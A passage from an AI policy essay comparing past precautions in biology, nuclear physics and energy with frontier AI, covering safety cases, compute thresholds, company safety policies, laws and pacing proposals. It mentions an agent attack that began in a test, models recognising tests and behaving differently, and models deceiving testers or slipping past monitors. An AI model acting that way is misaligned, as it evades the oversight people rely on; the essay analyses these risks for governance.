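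Restraint on heritable genome editing depended even more on goodwill. Changes to an embryo's DNA can pass to all its descendants, and early editing tools sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use such editing to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. They set no end date and had no power to enforce the statement.

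In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy but had not spoken out publicly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime. The only other publicly known birth from an edited embryo came from the same project. The norm against heritable editing has therefore held, with the help of criminal law. People have given up little by following it so far, because parents can usually avoid passing on a serious genetic disease by selecting embryos. The norm may be harder to keep now that investors are interested. In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study heritable editing.

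A secret breach of this norm harms a few children at most. If a breach instead produced a system that could spread beyond its makers' control, discovering the first breach afterward might be too late.

### Mirror life and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

Scientists warned against creating mirror life before anyone could do so. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and living things mostly use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that natural predators might be unable to control them. The bacteria could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world.

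Some of these scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves. They thought the first one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody make one without compelling evidence of safety, which places the burden of proof on the maker. They did not oppose mirror molecules in general, which may be useful as medicines. At follow-up meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers disagreed about which earlier steps to restrict, including making a mirror ribosome, the machinery a cell would need to make its own mirror proteins. So far the restraint has required almost no sacrifice, so it is unclear whether it would hold if someone had a strong motive to break it.

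The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced a danger they could calculate. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this couldn't happen. The argument is that the reaction dies out if the hot gas always loses more energy as radiation than the reactions release.

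Before they tested the first bomb in July 1945, the Manhattan Project's leaders were satisfied that it would not ignite the atmosphere. The best-known technical report on the question, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, dates from 1946. It found a runaway reaction unlikely but still recommended further work. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later reportedly said that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, though it is unclear how anyone could have calculated that figure.

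This was a demand for evidence of safety before an irreversible act, not for certainty, and meeting it took only some of the physicists' time. The check was weakened by the fact that the people who made it were also building the bomb and worked in secret. A later mistake shows how much can depend on one assumption. In 1954, American designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The fallout harmed Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

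### Counting false alarms

Critics of precaution say it produces many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner examined this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*. They built on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). By searching the literature and interviewing experts, they found 88 cases somebody had described as needless regulation.

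A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk, and if later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose it. To judge the evidence, Hansen and Tickner looked first for international scientific reviews, then for national ones, and then for individual studies. Their full list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
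|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu vaccination |

The other false alarms were American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, slow American approval of irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a blight ruined the harvest again. The swine flu programme did the most harm. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population after an outbreak among soldiers at one base, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports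 of 107 cases, including six deaths.

One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Other officials thought distributing it would then take too long. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want a similar reserve of tools for slowing AI.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected that the criteria can label even a nonexistent risk "real". For example, the earlier study sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as fact, or a statistical association as a proven cause. The 2013 version lists monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration classes this flavour enhancer as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

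The number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36 if regulators had acted in all 32 unsettled cases and all the risks proved imaginary. Because the collection was drawn from complaints, it also can't be used to estimate the share of all precautions that were mistaken. Hansen and Tickner show that critics of precaution chose many bad examples. But Hansen and Tickner don't have the representative sample of false alarms and missed dangers needed to support their larger claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers.

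Premise 5 faces a further difficulty because the response to a real danger can still be excessive. Under their definition, such a case is not a false alarm. The two best-known complaints about excessive caution concern Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops and the retreat from nuclear power, and both are largely of this kind.

### Genetically modified crops and nuclear power

Europeans feared that genetically modified (GM) crops might cause allergies, harm insects or pass their new genes to wild plants. From late 1998 until May 2004, the European Union approved no new ones. It resumed approvals after adopting rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. Many governments kept resisting GM crops, and since 2015 EU law has let them ban cultivation for reasons other than safety. Almost the only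 GM crop grown in Europe is one type of maize, mostly in Spain.

Hansen and Tickner listed GM crops as unsettled, and Taleb and colleagues consider them a risk of ruin. But a 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than conventional ones. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim's 2014 analysis of earlier studies found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22% and cut the quantity of pesticide by 37%. Poorer countries had more to lose than rich Europeans, who could easily forgo such gains. Zambia refused American GM maize during a severe food shortage in 2002, partly because it feared for its exports to Europe. The European restraint began as a pause until better rules were in place, but much of Europe continued it after they were.

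Nuclear power provides the strongest evidence that caution can lead to deaths. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity, and it shut its last reactors in 2023. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022) used hourly power plant data to estimate what would have happened without the closures after Fukushima. It found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, and that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*.

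These figures depend on estimates of how many people a given amount of pollution kills. The closures also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of new radioactive waste, but Jarvis concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. People notice an accident more readily than deaths from air pollution spread across a country, and emLab's *Out of phase* reports that 81% of Germans still supported the policy in a 2015 survey.

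Japan's shutdown of its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident did harm partly by raising electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimate that deaths from higher electricity prices exceeded deaths from the accident within about four years, if their results hold for the whole country. Their figure for the accident includes 130 projected deaths from radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation. Most of the deaths they attribute to the accident therefore also resulted from a precaution, though the evacuation reduced people's exposure to radiation.

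Estimates for the whole world are much less certain. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) studied the sharp slowdown in plant construction after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports its estimate that the disaster led to 389 fewer plants and the loss of 318 million years of life in democracies. The estimate assumes that construction would otherwise have continued on its earlier trend. Hansen and Tickner point out that American orders had collapsed even before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, mostly for economic reasons. Utilities ordered only 11 reactors between 1975 and 1978.

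Makarin and colleagues also found that after Chernobyl, American politicians' votes against nuclear power became strongly associated with donations from fossil-fuel interests. This suggests that a rival industry could benefit from public fear, and an AI company might similarly support safety rules that burden its competitors more than itself.

### How AI compares

The table compares the cases with frontier AI on five points that affect whether restraint is workable and worth its cost.

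| Technology | Number of actors | Commercial stakes | Visibility of the activity | Clarity of the danger | Natural stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Few laboratories | Low | Good, through grants and publications | Specific fears, little evidence | Before listed experiments |
| Gain-of-function research | Few specialised laboratories | Low | Good for public grants, poor elsewhere | Clear mechanism, disputed odds | Before altering listed viruses |
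| Heritable genome editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Low in 2018, now rising | Poor | Clear for the child | Before a pregnancy |
| Mirror life | Very few laboratories | Very low | Good so far | Detailed mechanism, no direct test | Before the first living cell |
| Atmospheric ignition | One project | None | Full for its leaders, none for the public | Open to calculation | Before the first explosion |
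| GM crops | Several large companies | High | Good, since inspectors can test plants | Many different fears | Before planting |
| Nuclear power | Governments and utilities | High | Very good | Well understood | Before building or restarting a reactor |
| Frontier AI | Few leading companies, many followers | Very high | Good for data centres, poor for the work inside | Some real incidents, disputed extreme | None agreed |

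Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, which gives some hope for an agreement among a group similar in size to the one at Asilomar. But rivals can catch up as methods spread and chips improve. Publishing a model's weights can also give it thousands of new users at once, whereas Berg's group did not have to worry about another laboratory copying a finished product overnight.

The greatest difference between AI and the cases where scientists stopped voluntarily is the amount of money at stake. Berg's warning about company researchers already applies to AI, whose leading developers are mostly companies with investors to repay. Governments have restrained profitable industries, including GM crops and nuclear power, but they did so by law and with strong public support, and they often accepted large losses.

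Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a small biology laboratory, but they can't tell from outside whether its chips are used to serve customers or to automate research on the next model. In this respect, AI research is closer to He Jiankui's work than to nuclear power. Insiders knew about his work before the authorities did, which suggests that protecting whistleblowers could be as useful as inspecting buildings.

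The danger from AI is less clear than the one the bomb's designers examined. They knew enough physics to compare energy gained with energy lost, but nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI system will escape control. A regulator could still require developers to analyse the worst case before acting, as the bomb's designers did, and have outsiders check the work, but it could not expect an equally firm answer. Unlike the Asilomar scientists, AI regulators have actual misbehaviour to study, from the incidents of 2026.

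Mirror life has an obvious threshold, because a cell either lives and reproduces or it doesn't. AI ability increases gradually, and each new model is useful for much the same reasons that it might be dangerous. Regulators would have to choose a threshold, such as a certain test score or the point at which AI does most of a company's research. Developers would then have reasons to dispute the measurement or stop just short of the threshold.

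At Asilomar, a short pause was exchanged for graded precautions, which were loosened as evidence arrived. This is the part of the history that applies best to AI, and it supports the short, conditional delays for which premise 5 is easiest to defend. AI would need binding rules for the same result, because its developers have much more to gain from breaking a promise. The European cases show that a pause needs a stated condition for ending, or it may outlast its purpose, as it did with GM crops. They also show that officials must consider what people will use instead, since German coal did more damage than the reactors it replaced were likely to do. A halt to AI development in one country could fail in the same way if it moved the work to less careful companies elsewhere.

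The precedent for a long ban is weaker. The norms against creating gene-edited babies and mirror bacteria have mostly held, but few people lose much by obeying them. Superintelligence would attract far more money and military interest. Nuclear arms control is a closer model for restraint under that pressure, though it began after the weapons existed, and several states still have them.

These cases are few, and writers on AI tend to choose them because they are famous or suit an argument. Such lists rarely include scientists who quietly dropped a dangerous project or officials whose modest rule worked without controversy. Even a complete list could not include a case in which people failed to hold back and humanity died out, because nobody would have been left to record it. Humanity's survival of every past mistake is therefore weak evidence that it will survive the next one.

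## Requiring evidence of safety before training or release

The mildest policies for frontier AI resemble the rules that came out of Asilomar. Developers may continue their work if they meet conditions that become stricter as the danger grows. A complete policy has six parts. Someone sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model must meet stricter safety requirements. The developer tests its model against the threshold, adds safeguards if the model has reached it, and writes a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. An independent reviewer assesses the safety case, and someone has the power to refuse permission. Neither the European Union nor any American state yet requires all six.

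### How each step can fail

A good threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as enabling people with little training to make a biological weapon. These abilities are hard to identify in advance. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei draws on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy to warn that requirements of little importance can take up 95% of a company's compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are not covered at all.

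Tests can miss an ability if the testers give the model too little time or the wrong tools, or if later post-training adds the ability. The company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* therefore typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after it. Testing can itself be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently elsewhere.

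Each safeguard works against only some dangers. A filter that blocks questions about viruses does not stop thieves from copying a model's weights, and neither filters nor protections against theft would contain an agent that attacks its developer's computers. Developers also turn off safeguards for some of their own work, as OpenAI did for ExploitGym.

Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A safety case for a chatbot would therefore not cover the same model doing research inside the company.

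An argument that a model is safe can fail even when each piece of evidence is sound. As an invented example, suppose a model does a million research tasks a day and attempts something dangerous in one out of every 10,000, or 100 times a day. Two monitors each miss 10% of these attempts. If the monitors fail independently, one attempt a day gets past both (100 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if both rely on the model's written reasoning, they may miss the same attempts, in which case ten a day get through. A reviewer therefore has to examine the argument's assumptions, such as whether the monitors fail independently, as closely as the test results.

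Reviewers need access to the model and enough independence to criticise it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Aviation shows how much independence can matter. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

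A company that makes the final decision about training or releasing its own model loses revenue whenever it decides against doing so. A government agency does not have that conflict of interest, but it might act too slowly or use its power to reward political allies. If the agency can block only public release, the developer may keep using the model internally.

### Computing power or ability as the trigger

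A law also needs a simple way to determine which models it covers. Many laws use the number of arithmetic operations in training, because developers can estimate it before they start. A common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁶ that several American laws and bills use. With 40 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold.

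That figure becomes a poorer guide to a model's ability as algorithms improve. If efficiency keeps roughly tripling every year, a developer could match one of today's 10²⁶-operation models two years from now with about a ninth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model. A fixed number may also eventually cover harmless models that need that many operations.

Some proposals instead use cost and revenue to decide which systems to cover. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Taken literally, the revenue test would exempt a new system during its first year on sale, as well as a company that spent years developing a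 superintelligence before selling anything.

Capability thresholds are more directly tied to the danger, but a developer cannot apply them until it has a model to test. They also give the developer a reason to test poorly. Regulators should probably use computing power or research spending to decide who must test, and the capabilities found to decide what those developers must do next. Developers just below the computing or spending threshold would still avoid testing, so regulators would need the power to extend the requirements to models that turn out to be unusually capable.

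### What companies have promised

METR introduced the idea of a company safety policy with capability thresholds in 2023. That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ranked models by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic pledged to pause if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports and dropped that pledge, so it no longer promises to pause if a competitor is close behind.

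The change shows a weakness in any promise one company makes alone. A pledge to pause would matter most during a race, which is also when a developer is most likely to face a close competitor. Anthropic could argue that a pause would hand the lead to a less careful company.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. The 2025 version let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which extends safety cases from releasing a model to training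 it. This is useful because the research model behind most of the July attack was never on sale.

Later that month, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, governments may later want to turn these steps into law.

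The accord created no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Its four commitments also don't specify when a company must withhold a model, so a company could carry out all of them, receive an alarming audit, and release the model anyway. Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations had urged Senate leaders to have the government set binding standards (ARI, 2026).

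Voluntary promises may still have some legal force. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, it claimed that the company's safety statements were deceptive. If the claim succeeds, companies will have more reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

### What existing laws require

The European Union, California and New York have made some of these steps compulsory. The table lists the main duties for developers of frontier models.

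| Law | Who is covered | What developers must do | From when | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
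| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same companies as in California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

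Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents.

None of the laws in the table requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. The EU comes closest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers are mainly for models on the European market, so they would do little about a research model that a company doesn't release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with the EU and California laws, covers internal use only for risks that arise when models get around oversight, and only in some cases. California does require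 large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of internal use.

The maximum fines also differ greatly. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's is 0.2% of that revenue per violation, while the EU's is at least 3%. Companies competing for tens of billions of dollars could treat the American fines as a minor expense, although they might still fear the publicity.

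California is now considering stronger rules. It has passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. In November 2026 an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, license the auditors and consider assigning them to companies. CalMatters reports that the panel would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The recommendations will not take effect unless the legislature acts on them.

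### Amodei's aviation model and the bills in Congress

Amodei supported transparency laws while the dangers were unclear, because he feared that detailed rules would target the wrong dangers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he argues that the dangers are now clear enough for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. A qualified outsider would have to test models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests, with protections against political favouritism.

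The outside tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Private testers might attract more experts and update their methods faster, but they could compete for business by being lenient. California's idea of assigning auditors to companies would weaken that incentive. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the form these rules take, since they could protect it from rivals that spend less on safety.

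Aviation is a better model for the procedure than for the evidence. Engineers understand why wings fail, can usually test them until they break, and have decades of accident records. AI developers have no comparable theory or record. Amodei accepts that the comparison with aviation may not last. He thinks the most powerful systems could come to resemble nuclear materials, which would call for stricter rules than the ones he proposed in June.

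Aviation law also covers the period before certification. Test pilots need special permission to fly an experimental aircraft and normally have to keep it away from crowded areas. The June proposal mainly covers deployment, with less on experiments like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. At the end of November, Amodei went further and called for risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

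Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that it covers companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside evaluators would regularly review these companies and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The bill's power to stop a model is much narrower than the one in Amodei's essay, and other proposals set different conditions:

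| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | The Department of Homeland Security | After an incident outside structured testing |
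| California panel | State officials, with court review afterwards | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of control |

The California details come from *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* by UA.News, and the FRONTIER Act details come from *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) by Rep. Trahan's office.

All four are emergency measures that officials could use only once they had evidence of serious danger. In an approval system, a developer would have to supply evidence of safety before going ahead. The July attack probably would not have triggered any of the four, because the damage was far below $1 billion and people could still shut the agents down. Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill would not cover it either, because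 the attack began inside a test, with a model that was not on sale.

A regulator with the power to stop models also needs competent staff. The FRONTIER Act would have an official in the Commerce Department write the rules for safety frameworks and license the auditors. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions. Inspectors without a secure budget or enough specialists might approve whatever companies sent them, or delay everything.

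Congress may not pass any of these bills soon. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need 4 Republican votes to pass the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks more modest measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protections, might win that much support.

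### Liability and insurance as alternatives

Governments could instead let developers release what they like and hold them liable for any harm. Regulators often know less about a product than the company that makes it, and this approach would not require them to predict which abilities will prove dangerous. A developer that expected to pay for accidents would have its own reason to prevent them.

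Liability works only if the company can pay. For example, a company worth $50 billion might run a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $500 million. Spending $1 billion to remove the risk would not be worthwhile for the company, although it would save everyone else far more. The problem is worse for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

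Compulsory insurance would solve part of the problem, because an insurer could inspect the company and charge more for risky work. But insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and none exist for AI catastrophes. They also avoid risks where a single claim could bankrupt them. The United States faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power. Since 1957 the Price–Anderson Act has capped what reactor operators must pay for an accident. It now also requires them to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage. A similar fund for AI would help compensate survivors of a large accident, but a cap on payments would weaken companies' incentive to prevent one.

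California's case against OpenAI shows that courts can act before a disaster. The state wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct at issue, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has. But California filed the suit four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. If AI is progressing rapidly, even a ruling in the state's favor might address practices that OpenAI had long since abandoned.

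Liability and approval can work together. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want AI companies to have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and the government to be able to block unsafe models. Liability is better suited to harms that victims can prove and companies can pay for, such as stolen data. Approval is easier to justify for the rare models that could do irreversible damage.

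### Cost, open models and unreliable tests

Industry groups warn that safety rules would slow the spread of AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that replacing state AI laws with one federal standard would save the US government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence of what testing a few frontier models would cost.

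CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a good argument for common definitions and a shared system of audits. It is a weaker argument against frontier rules, because California's main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. Delay may be a bigger problem than paperwork, especially if a review takes a year instead of two weeks.

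Open models are a harder problem, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot shut down every copy, even if ordered to. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A safety case for publication would therefore have to show that the model is safe even after determined people have altered it. Reviewers could test this by trying to remove the safeguards themselves. A developer could also sell access for several months before publishing the weights, to see what users do with the model.

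These conditions might keep the most capable models closed, which would strengthen the large companies whose power LeCun fears. Open models also have defensive uses, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July attack. Regulators could limit these drawbacks by restricting publication only of models that cross a threshold, but a national rule would not stop people from downloading a dangerous model published abroad.

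The most serious objection is that the tests may be too unreliable to justify a decision. If 20% of new models were dangerous, and a test caught half of those while never rejecting a safe one, then 11% of the models that passed would still be dangerous. A test that caught 90% of the dangerous models would lower the figure to about 2%. An official certificate based on an unreliable test could do harm by leading hospitals or armies to trust a model more than the evidence justified.

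Regulators could ask for more than a single test, including evidence from the training process, records of how the model behaved in earlier work, and barriers that would hold even if the model were misaligned. They could also start with a small trial, though this would not expose a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious damage. If a regulator concludes that no available evidence could rule out that danger, it must either approve the model on weaker evidence or make the developer wait for better tests.

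## Slowing the pace of development

Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. It works best if every frontier company slows down together; a regulator that makes one developer wait for better tests slows only that developer. Supporters of pacing want development to continue, unlike people who want a ban.

### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed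 one.

The companies had little reason to comply, because each would have had to trust its rivals to stop too, and nobody could check. Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4" either. Even full compliance might have changed little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that time could not act as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But the signatories also wanted to use the six months for shared safety protocols and outside audits. That work did not need stronger models, and Amodei now wants much of it.

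*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of AI companies in July 2026, asked that tools for slowing AI development be ready in case they were needed. It did not propose a date, length or capability limit for a slowdown. The request carried weight because many of the signatories could see work that their companies had not released. But such tools have no effect until someone decides to use them, and the signatories left that decision open.

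### Amodei's first essay

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing development. He wrote that AI's growing role in AI research had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The Epoch index shows no such change, although METR's later estimate that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed fits his claim. He also feared that more capable agents could repeat the July attack, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of them might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

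His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Step 2 could be illegal without government help, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. For step 3, he describes four levels of agreement: bans on dangerous uses such as developing biological weapons, safety assessments before release, limits on self-improvement, and restrictions on the overall pace. He expects agreements on dangerous uses and safety testing to be easier to reach than a global slowdown.

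Amodei names four uses for the time gained, one for each of the gaps in containment, alignment, explanation and measurement. Companies would pursue "operational excellence" by repairing weaknesses in their monitoring, isolation, data management and training environments. Alignment researchers would try to keep models safe as they become more capable. Interpretability researchers would look inside the models for the causes of unexpected behaviour. Evaluators would build broader tests and carry out independent audits, since powerful models may evade current tests.

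Amodei prefers checkpoints to a pause of fixed length. Once a model reached a certain level of ability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before training it further or deploying it. He also considers limits on computing power and on the use of AI in AI research, but thinks companies could get around these more easily. An advantage of checkpoints is that the length of the delay depends on how quickly safety work succeeds. But a model that can deceive its testers might still pass too early.

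Altman agreed that pacing is needed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan depends on the evaluators, because no company will slow down for long if it suspects its rivals are cheating. The evaluators would have access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions on confidential and security-related material. They would check training as well as finished models. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

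In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argues that the comparison leaves out what makes bank supervision work. Banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, and they face heavy fines for breaking the rules. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth as much for similar work alongside the company's staff would eventually apply for those jobs, while well-paid evaluators might depend on the company's investors. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, an energy company it audited until Enron collapsed in 2001.

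Anthropic began working with METR in October. In November, METR established that the company's development had sped up, which outsiders could not have done on their own, but Anthropic still decided which evidence to redact. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter, thezvi, that companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

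A government could remove some of these weaknesses by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a levy on all frontier companies, and making them wait before taking a job at a company they had inspected. It could also require companies to show regulators any evidence they withheld from the public.

### Five principles for a law

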